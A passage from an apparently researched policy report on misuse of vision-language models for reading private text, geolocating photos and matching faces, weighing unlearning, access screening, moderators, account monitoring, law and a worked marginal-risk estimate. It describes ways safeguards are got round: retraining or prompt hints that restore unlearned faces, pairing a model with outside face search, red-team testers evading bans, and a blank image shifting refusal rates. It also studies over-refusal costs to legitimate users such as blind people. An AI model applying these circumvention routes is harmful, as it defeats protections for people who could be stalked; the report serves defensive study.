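A developer can't remove a model's ability to read text without making it less useful for documents, signs and screens. Removing only the ability to read something narrower, such as number plates, is difficult because plates consist of ordinary letters and digits. VIPE suggests that a model can learn to ignore a recognisable type of text, and perhaps this approach would work for plates too, but it couldn't distinguish an accountant's use of an invoice from a fraudster's.

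Geolocation draws on general knowledge of the world, and a model without that knowledge could not say which country a dish comes from or recognise the Eiffel Tower. A more modest plan would delete only place names more specific than a city from the training captions. A model with web search might still read a street sign and look it up, though. To test how much this plan achieves, researchers could train small models with and without the detailed names, then compare how often they place a photo within 1 km of where it was taken and how well they answer ordinary geography questions.

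### When other people have the weights

Removing a skill matters most for models with open weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train the refusals away. Only removal denies the skill to every user, and it works only until someone trains the skill back in.

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how easily that happens. They chose ten celebrities whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B could recognise and used 13 methods to make it forget three of them. They then trained the altered models further, either on pictures like the forgotten ones or on different but related material. In a third test, they put hints about the person in the prompt without any retraining. Many of the methods remained vulnerable to these attacks, and Lin and colleagues conclude that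 current methods often hide knowledge instead of removing it.

The retraining tests are a little artificial because the correct answers came from the original model, and an attacker who had that model wouldn't need to repair the altered one. But anyone can collect named photos without the original model, whether of a celebrity or of a former partner or classmate whom the model may never have been able to name.

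This also makes recovery hard to interpret. If a model names someone after training on 100 labelled photos, it may have recovered an old memory or simply learned a new face. The way to tell is to train a comparable model that never knew the person:

head start = photos needed by the model that never knew ÷ photos needed by the altered model

If the first model needs 200 photos and the altered one needs 20, the head start is 200 divided by 20, or 10, and the altered model had kept most of the skill it seemed to have lost. A head start close to 1 would mean the skill had really been removed, but this would offer little protection if both models needed only 20 photos, because the skill would be easy to teach again.

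The ImageNet study suggests that relearning may be easy even after careful filtering. Yang, Yau and colleagues gave networks that had trained on blurred faces 5,000 clear headshots, labelled for features such as smiling or wearing glasses. Six of the eight networks then scored higher on the task than matching networks that had trained on clear faces all along, mostly by a small margin. This shows that a network can learn a new skill with faces without having seen them clearly before. It doesn't prove that identification would return as easily, because recognising a person is much harder than recognising a smile.

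A developer who plans an open release should report the model's score on the skill right after removal, and how much data and computing it takes to restore the skill. If restoring it takes an afternoon and a few hundred photos, removal will stop casual users but not determined ones. The developer may then have to consider withholding the weights.

### Getting the skill from another tool

An attacker can also add a separate tool instead of retraining the model, as the student project I-XRAY did with a face search service. A free text-reading model with fewer than a billion parameters can transcribe a stolen payslip and pass the text to a model that can't process images. Agents make such combinations easier because they can call the separate tool themselves.

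This objection is strongest for reading and face matching, where dedicated tools are at least as good as general models. It is weaker for geolocation because, although retrieval software exists, a general model can also combine clues such as a shop name and the style of a kerb, and explain its guess to someone with no training. Other tools could not replace this ability as easily, but it is also one of the hardest to remove.

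Removing a skill can still be worthwhile when it does ordinary users very little harm. Blurring faces before training seems to meet that condition for many recognition tasks, and it would prevent some accidental naming of people even if a determined stalker could still use a face search service. Removing text reading falls far short of the condition because it would hurt blind users and office workers every day, while a thief could download free software that reads text.

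## Controlling access and use after release

A company that runs a model as an online service can control who uses the model's skills and how without removing them. It can screen customers, leave features out of the product, block certain requests and answers, and close accounts. If those controls fail, the user or the company may still face legal penalties. Someone trying to find a stranger's home would encounter the controls in roughly that order.

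### Who may use the skill

An application for access can show who is asking and why, which a photo and a question don't. Screening applicants lowers s, the share of users who mean harm, in the earlier comparison of s × H with (1 − s) × B. This makes it easier to justify answering everyone who is approved.

In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to face recognition in three of its cloud services. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company set requirements for both the customer and the intended use. Existing customers had a year to get approval or lose access.

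Microsoft applied the restriction to identifying faces, verifying faces and recognising celebrities. It left face detection, which does not identify anyone, unrestricted. Restricting verification makes sense, because a customer could otherwise identify a stranger by comparing one photo with every staff portrait on a company's website.

Microsoft also withdrew features meant to infer a person's emotions, age or gender from their face. It argued that experts don't agree on what emotions are, that facial expressions don't reveal them reliably across groups, and that customers could use the labels to stereotype people or deny them services. It still planned to use these features in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

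However, approval depends largely on what the customer says it will do. A shop approved to check employees' identities could later use the same feature on its customers, and Microsoft would need audits or usage records to notice.

GeoSpy, a commercial geolocation service, had no screening at first. *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025) reports that its founder, Daniel Heinen, built it with his brothers as a side project and posted it on Reddit in about 2023. The public used it for months. In January 2025, 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reported that some users had asked for help stalking specific women. Heinen pushed back against those requests, but his company, Graylark Technologies, closed public access only after the reporter contacted him.

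By August 2025 the free version was no longer available, and Graylark was selling GeoSpy Pro mainly to law enforcement. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* quotes an October 2024 email in which an official in the Los Angeles Police Department's robbery and homicide division asked to start with a single licence for their own use. In early 2026, 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reported the first confirmed police purchases, by the Los Angeles department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida, which both planned to use the tool in criminal investigations.

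Closing GeoSpy to the public removed one easy way to locate photos, but people could still use other models. By April 2025, three months later, finding locations with OpenAI's newest reasoning models had become a viral trend, as Yang and colleagues note. Heinen told Silverman that using a language model for geolocation is "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". He has a product to sell, but he may be right about the hardest photos. 404 Media reports that GeoSpy can sometimes identify the exact building even from a picture taken indoors with no view of the street.

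Lukas Haas, Silas Alberti and Michal Skreta built PIGEON, a geolocation system, at Stanford University in 2023. It placed more than 40% of street-view images within 25 km of the true location and beat a leading GeoGuessr player. The researchers published the code so that others could check their work, but withheld the trained weights because people could misuse them.

Withholding PIGEON's weights denied people a ready-made tool, but this soon mattered much less. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4V with several specialised systems, including PIGEOTTO, a sibling of PIGEON for ordinary photos. With a prompt that worked from country down to street, GPT-4V did best at close range, placing 24% of a standard set of photos within 1 km of their true locations. Anyone with a paid subscription could use GPT-4V. The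 decision on PIGEON was still reasonable, because in 2023 the added risk looked larger and the team could release the weights later but could not take them back once released.

### When the police are the customers

Limiting a tool to the police prevents a former partner from misusing it through a free account, but officers can still misuse it. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that police might use geolocation on a photo that is evidence of a serious crime. In heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*, he objects to using it in bulk to build a location database or gather information on people who aren't suspects. He also fears that officers could arrest bystanders.

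Bulk use is affordable. The clue-listing method described in the section on geolocation costs at most 20 cents a photo, so locating 100,000 social media pictures would cost no more than $20,000. Police may also want to use a geolocation tool against people who have hurt nobody. Heinen shared a video, featuring Los Angeles, about using GeoSpy in relation to undocumented immigrants in sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration officers. Whether that counts as misuse depends on one's politics, but a rule that only police may use the tool still lets them use it for more than serious crimes.

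Each wrong or improper answer may also do more harm. A wrong street may lead an officer to search an innocent family's home, but would only waste a stalker's time. Screening that admits only police may therefore lower s and raise H, so their product could rise or fall.

Microsoft and Amazon both paused sales of face recognition to US police in 2020, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft scraps some AI facial analysis tools*. A vendor could instead sell to police but require a case number for every search, keep a log that officers can't edit, let an outside auditor sample the log, and forbid arrests based on the result alone. Detroit accepted that last condition for face searches after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams.

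Conditions like these need outside scrutiny, which varies from place to place. Reporters learned of the American purchases by requesting police emails under public records laws. In Britain, when someone asked Greater Manchester Police similar questions in 2025, the force would neither confirm nor deny that it held any information about GeoSpy, citing national security and law enforcement. One question was whether a person always checks the locations the software suggests, and the answer would be of little help to a criminal.

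### What the product offers

Most people use the features that a product puts in front of them. A face search that works with a glance through a pair of glasses will have far more users than one that requires taking a photo, uploading it and reading through web pages, even if both find the same name.

Meta came close to offering the first kind. On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that the company had put code for a feature called NameTag into its glasses' phone app. Once activated, NameTag would recognise people in the camera's view and alert the wearer. Meta had added the code over several updates that year while publicly saying it was still "thinking through" face recognition.

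More than 50 million phones had Meta's smart glasses app. Meta removed the facial recognition code the next day, which WIRED confirmed by examining the new version. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had said the feature "does not exist". That was true in the sense that no wearer could switch it on, but most people would take it to mean that Meta hadn't built it.

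Meta had also tried another company's technology. WIRED's later report, *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses*, described a licence from Rank One, a supplier to the US military. The licence covers face recognition and a check that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photo or a mask. Meta never made any face recognition system for the glasses active for users, and it deleted all such systems from the app on 5 June. But the licence remained active, so the deletion doesn't rule out Meta bringing face recognition back.

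The licence allows up to 10 million face templates, the stored vectors that a matcher compares. At a false match rate of one in a million, each search of a gallery that size would produce about ten false matches. The reporting does not show that Meta planned such a large gallery. The same feature would be much less dangerous with a small gallery of consenting friends, like the one suggested earlier for blind users. The size of the gallery and the consent of the people in it therefore matter more than whether the glasses have face recognition.

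Meta was already under public pressure when the code came to light. In April, more than 70 groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), demanded that Meta scrap NameTag, warning that it would let stalkers and abusers silently identify strangers. The timing suggests that publicity caused the removal, though Meta may have had other reasons.

WIRED's reporters found Meta's NameTag feature because its code was on people's phones, where anyone with the right expertise could inspect it. They couldn't have found it that way if Meta had kept the matching on its own servers. A company that promises not to offer a skill should therefore let an outside auditor examine its servers as well as its apps.

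Product design also covers what a model reveals without being asked. While Mendes and colleagues were collecting conversations with GPT-4V, their annotators noticed that it sometimes revealed a location nobody had asked for. A user who asks what kind of tree is in a friend's garden doesn't need the friend's address. The earlier test for private text that nobody asked about could also count unrequested locations, names and offers to find out more.

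Caps on volume hinder bulk misuse much more than misuse aimed at one person. A limit of 50 photos a day wouldn't affect a stalker who has one picture, but someone who wanted to locate 100,000 pictures would need, for example, 100 accounts for 20 days, which is expensive and easier to notice.

### Filtering the conversation

A filter can check a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. *GeoSAFE* (2025) describes a filter for questions about places, trained and tested on 11,694 prompts. The filter let through 4.6% of the unsafe prompts and blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. These are good results, but they come from a test on text, and a text filter has nothing to detect in a question like "Which street is this?"

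Checking the answer works better for such questions because the answer contains the street name. In 2024 Mendes and colleagues proposed a moderator, a second model that reads the conversation and blocks any message with too much location detail. An administrator or the photo's owner sets the limit at one of five levels: country, city, neighbourhood, the name of the exact place, or its coordinates. If the setting protects the city, the moderator should allow "the United States" but block "New Orleans" and anything more precise.

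A moderator that only searches for place names can miss messages that reveal a location through other clues. In one conversation, the user asked what the menu on a food truck revealed about the location. GPT-4V pointed out a telephone area code used around New Orleans and added that charbroiled oysters are typical of the city. The moderator also has to account for what the user has already learned, because it should block only messages that reveal something new.

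To test the idea, Mendes and colleagues built GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 conversations about 1,000 photos. They bought stock photos that resembled social media posts and paid annotators to question GPT-4V about them. Of the photos, 85% contained text. The annotators recorded what each of GPT-4V's 4,072 answers revealed. Some moderators were general models that followed instructions. For the others, the researchers trained a separate version of LLaVA, an open-weight model, for each level.

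The best moderators had an F1 score of about 0.8 when protecting the country, city or neighbourhood. If precision and recall were both 80%, one revealing message in five would get through. If errors were also independent, at least one message would get through in 49% of conversations with three such messages (1 − 0.8³). Names of exact places, such as restaurants, were harder to protect, and on these the trained moderators beat GPT-4V by 10 to 15%. Most of the open-weight models without this training did little better than chance.

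Training data was cheap. The human conversations cost about $6,400, while 1,000 artificial ones, in which GPT-4V played both roles, cost about $260. Moderators trained on the artificial conversations did slightly better than those trained on the same number of human ones, probably because the artificial ones were longer and so contained more examples.

Users can also combine several vague answers. Mendes and colleagues fed whatever the moderated conversations still revealed to a geocoder, a program that turns place descriptions into coordinates. Even with the best moderator, which was supposed to reveal only the country, the geocoder came within 20 km for 3% of photos. That rate may be acceptable to one worried person, but it would give a fraudster who processes a million photos 30,000 approximate locations.

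The test may also overstate how well the moderators work. The conversations were recorded in advance, so nobody could rephrase a request after a message was blocked, as a real user would.

#### From a fixed limit to the photo's context

Yang and colleagues criticise fixed limits for treating every photo alike, using the example of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. Someone who shares a picture of a famous landmark presumably doesn't mind viewers knowing where it is, but a moderator set to "country only" would still reveal only the country. The same setting might be sensible for a photo of a protest.

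In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adjusted the limit on location detail to each photo. They found that a model's internal state just before it answers is a better guide to the proper level of detail than the answer itself. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a simple calculation on that state matched the annotators' level for 57.6% of photos in VLM-GeoPrivacy, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compared with 47.3% for the model's own answers.

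Their method uses this hidden information in two steps. Let h be the internal state after the model has read the photo and the question, h̄ the average state over a set of example photos, and a the direction in which the states shift as the proper level of detail becomes more restrictive. The score

u = (h − h̄) · a

is high when the photo calls for silence and low when an exact answer is fine. Two thresholds divide the scores into "no location", "country or city" and "exact place". If the score falls in the top group, the system nudges the model's internal state towards less detail as it writes each word. In the bottom group it nudges towards more detail, and in the middle group it does nothing.

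The table compares this steering with other controls on Qwen3.5-4B.

| Control | Right level of detail | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Privacy policy in the instructions | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Same nudge towards less detail for every photo | 50.0% | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| Steering by context | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Further training | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

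Writing the policy into the model's instructions hardly helped. Steering cut excessive detail by about 13 points and made the model hold back only slightly more elsewhere. Further training reduced excessive detail much more, but the model then gave too little detail for more than a fifth of photos. The better choice depends on the product. The trained version might be better for a social network full of family pictures, while steering would probably be better for a travel app.

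Chen and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, and even the steered model gave too much detail for three in ten photos. Steering also requires access to the model's internal state, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

For the house with the green door, context sets the same limit no matter who asks. A setting chosen by the photo's owner has the advantage of recording what she wants, so nobody has to guess. On a social network with a built-in chatbot, she could forbid the chatbot to work out where her pictures were taken. But that protection ends once the stalker saves the photo and uploads it to a different service.

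### One correct flag in a hundred

An operator can also watch for misuse and act on the user afterwards. The difficulty is that misuse is rare. Let π be the share of requests that are malicious, d the share of those that a detector catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

d × π / (d × π + f × (1 − π))

Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about one in 106. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 336 hours, or about three and a half hours for each malicious request found.

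Catching the last 5% would barely change this. The false alarm rate matters far more:

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Flags per million requests | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 195 | 49% |

At the error rates *GeoSAFE* reports, about one flag in 43 would be correct. The prompts in its test are also probably easier to classify than real users' requests, many of which would be ambiguous even to a person.

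The share of requests that are malicious also matters. If it were one in 100, as it might be for a service used only for face searches, about half of the requests that the 1% detector flagged would be malicious. So a detector that is useless for a general chatbot can work well on a riskier product.

#### Watching the whole account

Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than one. Suppose every account sends 100 requests, one account in 10,000 belongs to a stalker, and ten of each stalker's requests are malicious. The operator uses the same 1% detector but reviews an account only after eight flags. If the errors are independent, about 99% of stalkers will reach eight flags, compared with about eight in a million harmless users. Among a million accounts, the reviewer would see roughly 99 stalkers and eight harmless people.

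In practice, errors aren't independent, because whatever makes one harmless request look suspicious often applies to the user's other requests too. Estate agents, insurance assessors and local reporters, for example, routinely ask about houses. If one account in 1,000 belonged to someone whose ordinary work repeatedly set off the detector, the reviewer would also see about 1,000 of these accounts. Only 9% of the reviewed accounts would then belong to stalkers, which is still ten times better than checking single requests.

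The operator also has to account for how much people use the service. If the threshold were two flags instead of eight, 26% of harmless users would reach it within 100 requests.

An operator can learn more from what a user's requests have in common than from how many of them are flagged. An estate agent asks about many houses with different owners, while a stalker may ask about a dozen pictures of one woman, first where she runs, then which café she visits, then which street her front door is on. Any one of these questions could be innocent, but few people have a good reason to ask all of them. A woman checking how much her own photos reveal might have one, so the operator should ask the user for an explanation before closing the account.

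Bans can come too late, and users can evade them. In the extortion and surveillance cases that Anthropic reported, the model had already done much of the work for these schemes before the company acted. A banned user can open a new account or move to another service, and some users may spread requests over several accounts from the start. Verifying every user's identity would make bans last longer, but it would also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those hiding from a stalker.

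Closing accounts after one flag would penalize users for about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one it caught. An operator could first respond more mildly, such as by giving a less precise answer or asking what the photo is for. It could ban accounts only after a person has reviewed them, and offer an appeal. A mistaken ban would seriously harm a blind user who depends on the service to read mail.

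#### What monitoring costs users

To find a pattern over several weeks, an operator has to keep something from each request for that long. If it keeps the images, it accumulates payslips, medical letters and pictures of people's homes and children. Thieves could steal these images, employees could browse them, and a court could order the operator to hand them over. In the example with the 1% detector, reviewers would also look at almost 10,000 harmless requests for every million.

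These burdens don't fall equally on all users. Blind people may photograph their medicines, bank letters and the inside of their homes many times a day, so they expose more to the operator than most users do, often with no good alternative.

Recognising that a dozen pictures show the same woman is also difficult. The most direct way is to match her face across everything the user has uploaded. The operator would then perform face recognition on a person who never agreed to it, to protect her from others doing the same. Comparing the user's questions, or checking whether the pictures came from the same web page, would be less intrusive but would miss some cases.

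An operator can reduce the exposure by storing risk scores instead of images, deleting most records after a fixed period, and letting a person review an account only after it has passed the threshold. Each step has drawbacks. For example, scores alone don't show whose house was in the picture, and an operator that deletes its records after 30 days won't see a pattern in the requests of someone who asks one question a month.

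### What the law reaches

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. This rules out one way of building a face search service. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

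The ban targets the gallery, which would also have been the hardest part of I-XRAY to replace. It doesn't cover a gallery that a company builds from its own customers' pictures, or the comparison of one photo with another. It probably doesn't apply to a vision-language model that can name a few celebrities from memory, because the model has no gallery. The Act also imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and that includes most stalkers.

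The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a location a model infers, and requires organisations to have a legal basis for processing it. It gives stronger protection to face data used to identify someone, which organisations can generally process only with explicit consent or under one of a few narrow exceptions.

GDPR doesn't include location among the sensitive types of data that get stronger protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, so identifying where a photo was taken might qualify if the place is an abortion clinic or a mosque. It wouldn't qualify if the place is an ordinary house, which is what a stalker wants to find. GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity. A court might decide that the exemption doesn't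 cover stalking, but a data protection authority would act too slowly to help someone in immediate danger from a former partner.

Enforcement is hard when the company is abroad. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company with a database of billions of scraped face images, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it did no business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

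The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company or person to tell people in writing and get their written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. Anyone whose rights under the act are violated can sue directly, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Since a 2024 amendment, a company that scans the same person many times in the same way owes damages only once, which reduces what it could owe for a product that scans faces continuously.

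Lawsuits under this act have been expensive enough to change what companies build. Facebook settled one over its photo-tagging feature for $650 million. If Meta had activated NameTag in Illinois and it had scanned passers-by, the company would probably have needed their written consent first, which is hard to get on the street. But the act doesn't cover location, and it exempts state and local government agencies, so it doesn't restrict face searches by the police.

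Legislators wrote location laws with phones in mind, so these laws may not cover location inferred from a photo. California's definition of precise location, the circle of 564 metres mentioned earlier, applies to data "derived from a device". The EU's rules on electronic communications define location data by the position of a user's equipment on a network. A company could argue that a street name worked out from a green door and a recycling bin meets neither definition, even though it is just as dangerous as a phone's coordinates. In California, someone could counter that a camera is also a device, but it would be risky to rely on that before a court has agreed.

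US law leaves a similar gap for police. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that officers generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of where someone's phone has been. They can look at a public social media page without a warrant. If they use a tool such as GeoSpy to locate every photo on that page, the result could resemble the phone record, but the ruling doesn't clearly require a warrant for it.

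Stalking and extortion are crimes whatever tools the offender uses, so a man who searches for his former partner can be prosecuted even where privacy law doesn't apply. This usually happens only after she knows he has found her. To prove how he did it, prosecutors may need the service's records of the photos he uploaded and the questions he asked, but companies delete such records to protect their other users.

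## Choosing controls for a release: a worked case

Every control stops some misuse, but it also costs money, reduces privacy or withholds answers that honest users needed. To choose among controls for a particular model, a developer needs to estimate how much the model would add to the harm people can already do.

### Where the idea of added risk comes from

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the idea to clarify a dispute about open weights. Some researchers had warned that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but anyone could already find that information on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask what a release adds to the risk from existing technology, closed models or some other stated reference point. Their method has six steps, shown here for a man who wants to find his former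 partner's home from a photo:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out. He has a phone, a few pictures and no technical skill.
2. Describe the existing risk. He can already use maps and search engines, or question mutual friends.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as stalking laws and privacy settings.
4. Gather evidence of what the release changes, for instance how much more often he would succeed.
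5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk, perhaps by editing photos before posting them.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

The method can lead to opposite conclusions for different threats. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. (Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so this conclusion may have changed.) They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without editing skills make such images on their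 own computers, and there were already victims.

Kapoor and colleagues say their method isn't a complete basis for a release decision. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover threats nobody has thought of.

### When small additions accumulate

Critics object that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, compares AI developers to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second, equally careless laboratory doesn't excuse the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every new model may look safe compared with those already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

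For example, suppose stalkers can find 5% of homes with maps and a search engine, and ten successive models each raise that by two percentage points. Each model looks almost harmless compared with the one before it, but together they raise the success rate to 25%. The developer of the tenth model compares it with a baseline of 23%, of which 18 points came from the first nine models.

AI companies reply that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help from another. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI added that it would announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, argues in *Risk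 Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a baseline fixed in the past could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It concedes, however, that a moving baseline allows "risk creep".

According to Williams and colleagues, the companies' reply holds for misuse only if the people who mean harm know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions roughly hold for plain text reading, because free OCR software is widely available. They are doubtful for geolocation, since a jealous man may ask the chatbot already on his phone. For faces, I-XRAY showed that someone can gain a lot by combining a language model with a face search service.

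A developer should therefore report how the new model compares with what people could do before vision-language models and with what they can do using today's tools. The first comparison shows how far the total risk has risen, and the second shows how much harm this developer's controls can still prevent. If the total risk has become unacceptable, one company can do little alone, and the remedy would have to be a common standard or a law.

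### Listing and testing the skills

A hypothetical company has trained a vision assistant and plans to offer it to the public as a hosted service, without web search at first. It is also considering releasing the model's weights publicly. All the company's figures are invented.

The company starts by listing what the model can do, including skills that nobody meant to train. The model can read text, parse documents, geolocate photos and match faces. For each skill, the company writes down who might misuse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. Most stalkers would be ordinary users, while a gang that processes stolen archives might include a skilled developer.

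The company then tests a version of the model trained to answer every request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also starts from such a version, because testing it shows how much harm would be possible if every safeguard failed.

### Comparing the model with existing tools

Next, the company gives the same photos and documents to people with a search engine, to existing software, and to the best open-weight model it can find. For a human baseline in geolocation, Jay and colleagues used eight volunteers, including themselves, who had little or no GeoGuessr experience. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a stalker may search for a whole weekend and already know the victim's city, so a baseline of casual volunteers would exaggerate what the model adds. The company should pay its testers for each home they find and tell them what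 a former partner would know.

In this example, the assistant reads text no better than free software and is worse than dedicated systems at searching large collections of faces. It makes document parsing somewhat cheaper. The largest gain is in geolocation, so the company first estimates the harm from geolocation misuse.

### Estimating the added harm

Clymer and colleagues calculate added harm from the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. Their full model also accounts for how long attackers are willing to spend, since safeguards work partly by using up their time. A simplified version is

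added harm = attempts × harm per success × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

These figures are illustrative. Users ask 10 million location questions a month, and 500 of them (one in 20,000) are malicious. The model raises the chance of success from 5% to 25%, so malicious users succeed 125 times a month instead of 25.

The company considers a refusal policy that stops 70% of malicious questions and wrongly declines 5% of legitimate ones. The 350 malicious users it stops go back to maps and search engines, where 5% succeed. The policy therefore prevents 70 of the 100 extra successes. It also wrongly refuses about 500,000 legitimate questions, or roughly 7,100 for each harm prevented.

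Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harms are. The table values each wrongful refusal at $1, so the policy costs about $500,000 a month. It uses two values for the average harm:

- $5,000, if victims mostly have to pay for new locks or a move.
- $60,000, if one victim in 100 suffers violence that the company values at $5 million and the others lose about $10,000 each.

Such prices are crude, but a company that refuses to set any still makes the same comparison without showing it.

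| Malicious share | Harms prevented a month | Value at $5,000 each | Value at $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 700 | $3.5 million | $42 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 70 | $350,000 | $4.2 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 7 | $35,000 | $420,000 |

The policy is worthwhile everywhere in the top row and nowhere in the bottom row. In the middle row, it is worthwhile only if the harm is severe. The result depends mostly on the malicious share and the severity, because either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Better detection of malicious questions matters much less, since stopping all of them would only raise the number of harms prevented from 70 to 100. Cutting wrongful refusals from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the burden on legitimate users tenfold, and the company has some control over that rate.

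The company can't measure the malicious share by reading a sample of questions. A sample of 10,000 would contain one malicious question about 40% of the time, and reviewers probably wouldn't recognise it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without AI, using historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement. To check whether a cybersecurity reviewer was paying attention, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent, along with the reasons for them. The company could use the same check when experts review its estimates of stalking.

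#### A narrower policy

For a policy to stop 70% of malicious questions but only 5% of legitimate ones, the malicious ones must tend to involve particular kinds of photo or wording, because a model treats identical requests alike.

Suppose photos of private homes account for 2% of all location questions but 80% of the malicious ones. The company could refuse 70% of questions about homes, regardless of who asks, and answer all other location questions. This narrow policy would prevent 56 harms a month and cause about 140,000 wrongful refusals, or 2,500 for each harm prevented. If preventing a harm is worth $5,000, the narrow policy's benefit is twice its cost, while the broad policy loses money. The narrow policy would cost even less if the assistant named the city instead of refusing.

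#### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate assumes that people who get a refusal go back to maps and search engines. If half of them switched to a rival assistant with a 25% success rate and no refusals, the broad policy would prevent 35 harms, and if all of them did, it would prevent none. But if every developer dropped its refusals for that reason, all 100 extra successes would happen every month, and no single developer would appear responsible.

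Clymer and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply when a few requests can cause significant harm. They had in mind attacks that take at least two weeks and many questions, which gives a developer time to notice, but a stalker may need only one street name. The estimate is useful for finding which assumptions matter, but it's too uncertain to justify a release by itself.

### Choosing the controls

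The next table gives the main use and the main weakness of each control.

| Skill | Refusal training | Removing the skill | Deployment controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reading | Declines obvious misuse, such as solving CAPTCHAs. Most harmful requests look like ordinary transcription. | Can make a model ignore contact details. People who need those details lose them too. | Limit bulk use and catch some instructions planted in images. Thieves can use free OCR software instead. |
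| Document parsing | Declines openly stated fraud or extortion. A fraudster's invoice looks like an accountant's. | Achieves little unless the model also loses its value for office work. | Cap volume and connect suspicious requests on one account. Honest firms also upload documents in bulk. |
| Geolocation | Withholds the street for photos of homes. Owners lose the answer along with stalkers. | Might reduce precision if training captions omit street names. Nobody has shown that this works, and web search could undo it. | Limit the detail of answers and reveal repeated searches for one person. A stalker may need only one answer. |
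| Face matching | Declines to name people or compare faces. It may also stop harmless descriptions for blind users. | Blurring faces in training images would probably reduce naming from memory. It may not prevent comparison of two faces. | Keep large face galleries out of the product. People can still use an outside face search service. |

For the hosted service, the company leaves text reading almost unrestricted, because refusing requests would hurt many users and barely slow a thief. It limits how many documents a new account can process in a day and lets verified businesses apply for a higher limit.

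The assistant gives exact locations for landmarks and shops but only the city for private homes, and it tells users when it has limited an answer. It describes people without naming them or comparing their faces. The company doesn't remove any skill from the finished model, but it plans to blur faces in the training images for its next one because doing so has little downside.

### Testing the controls

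The company now tests the complete service with plain, adversarial and legitimate requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying skilled testers to get past the safeguards and recording how long each success takes. Whenever the developer would have banned a tester's account, it adds time to the tester's score instead, to avoid interrupting the test.

The legitimate requests must include images. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers attached a blank picture to 1,319 harmless text requests and 655 harmful ones.

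| Model | Harmless requests refused, text only | With a blank image | Harmful requests refused, text only | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
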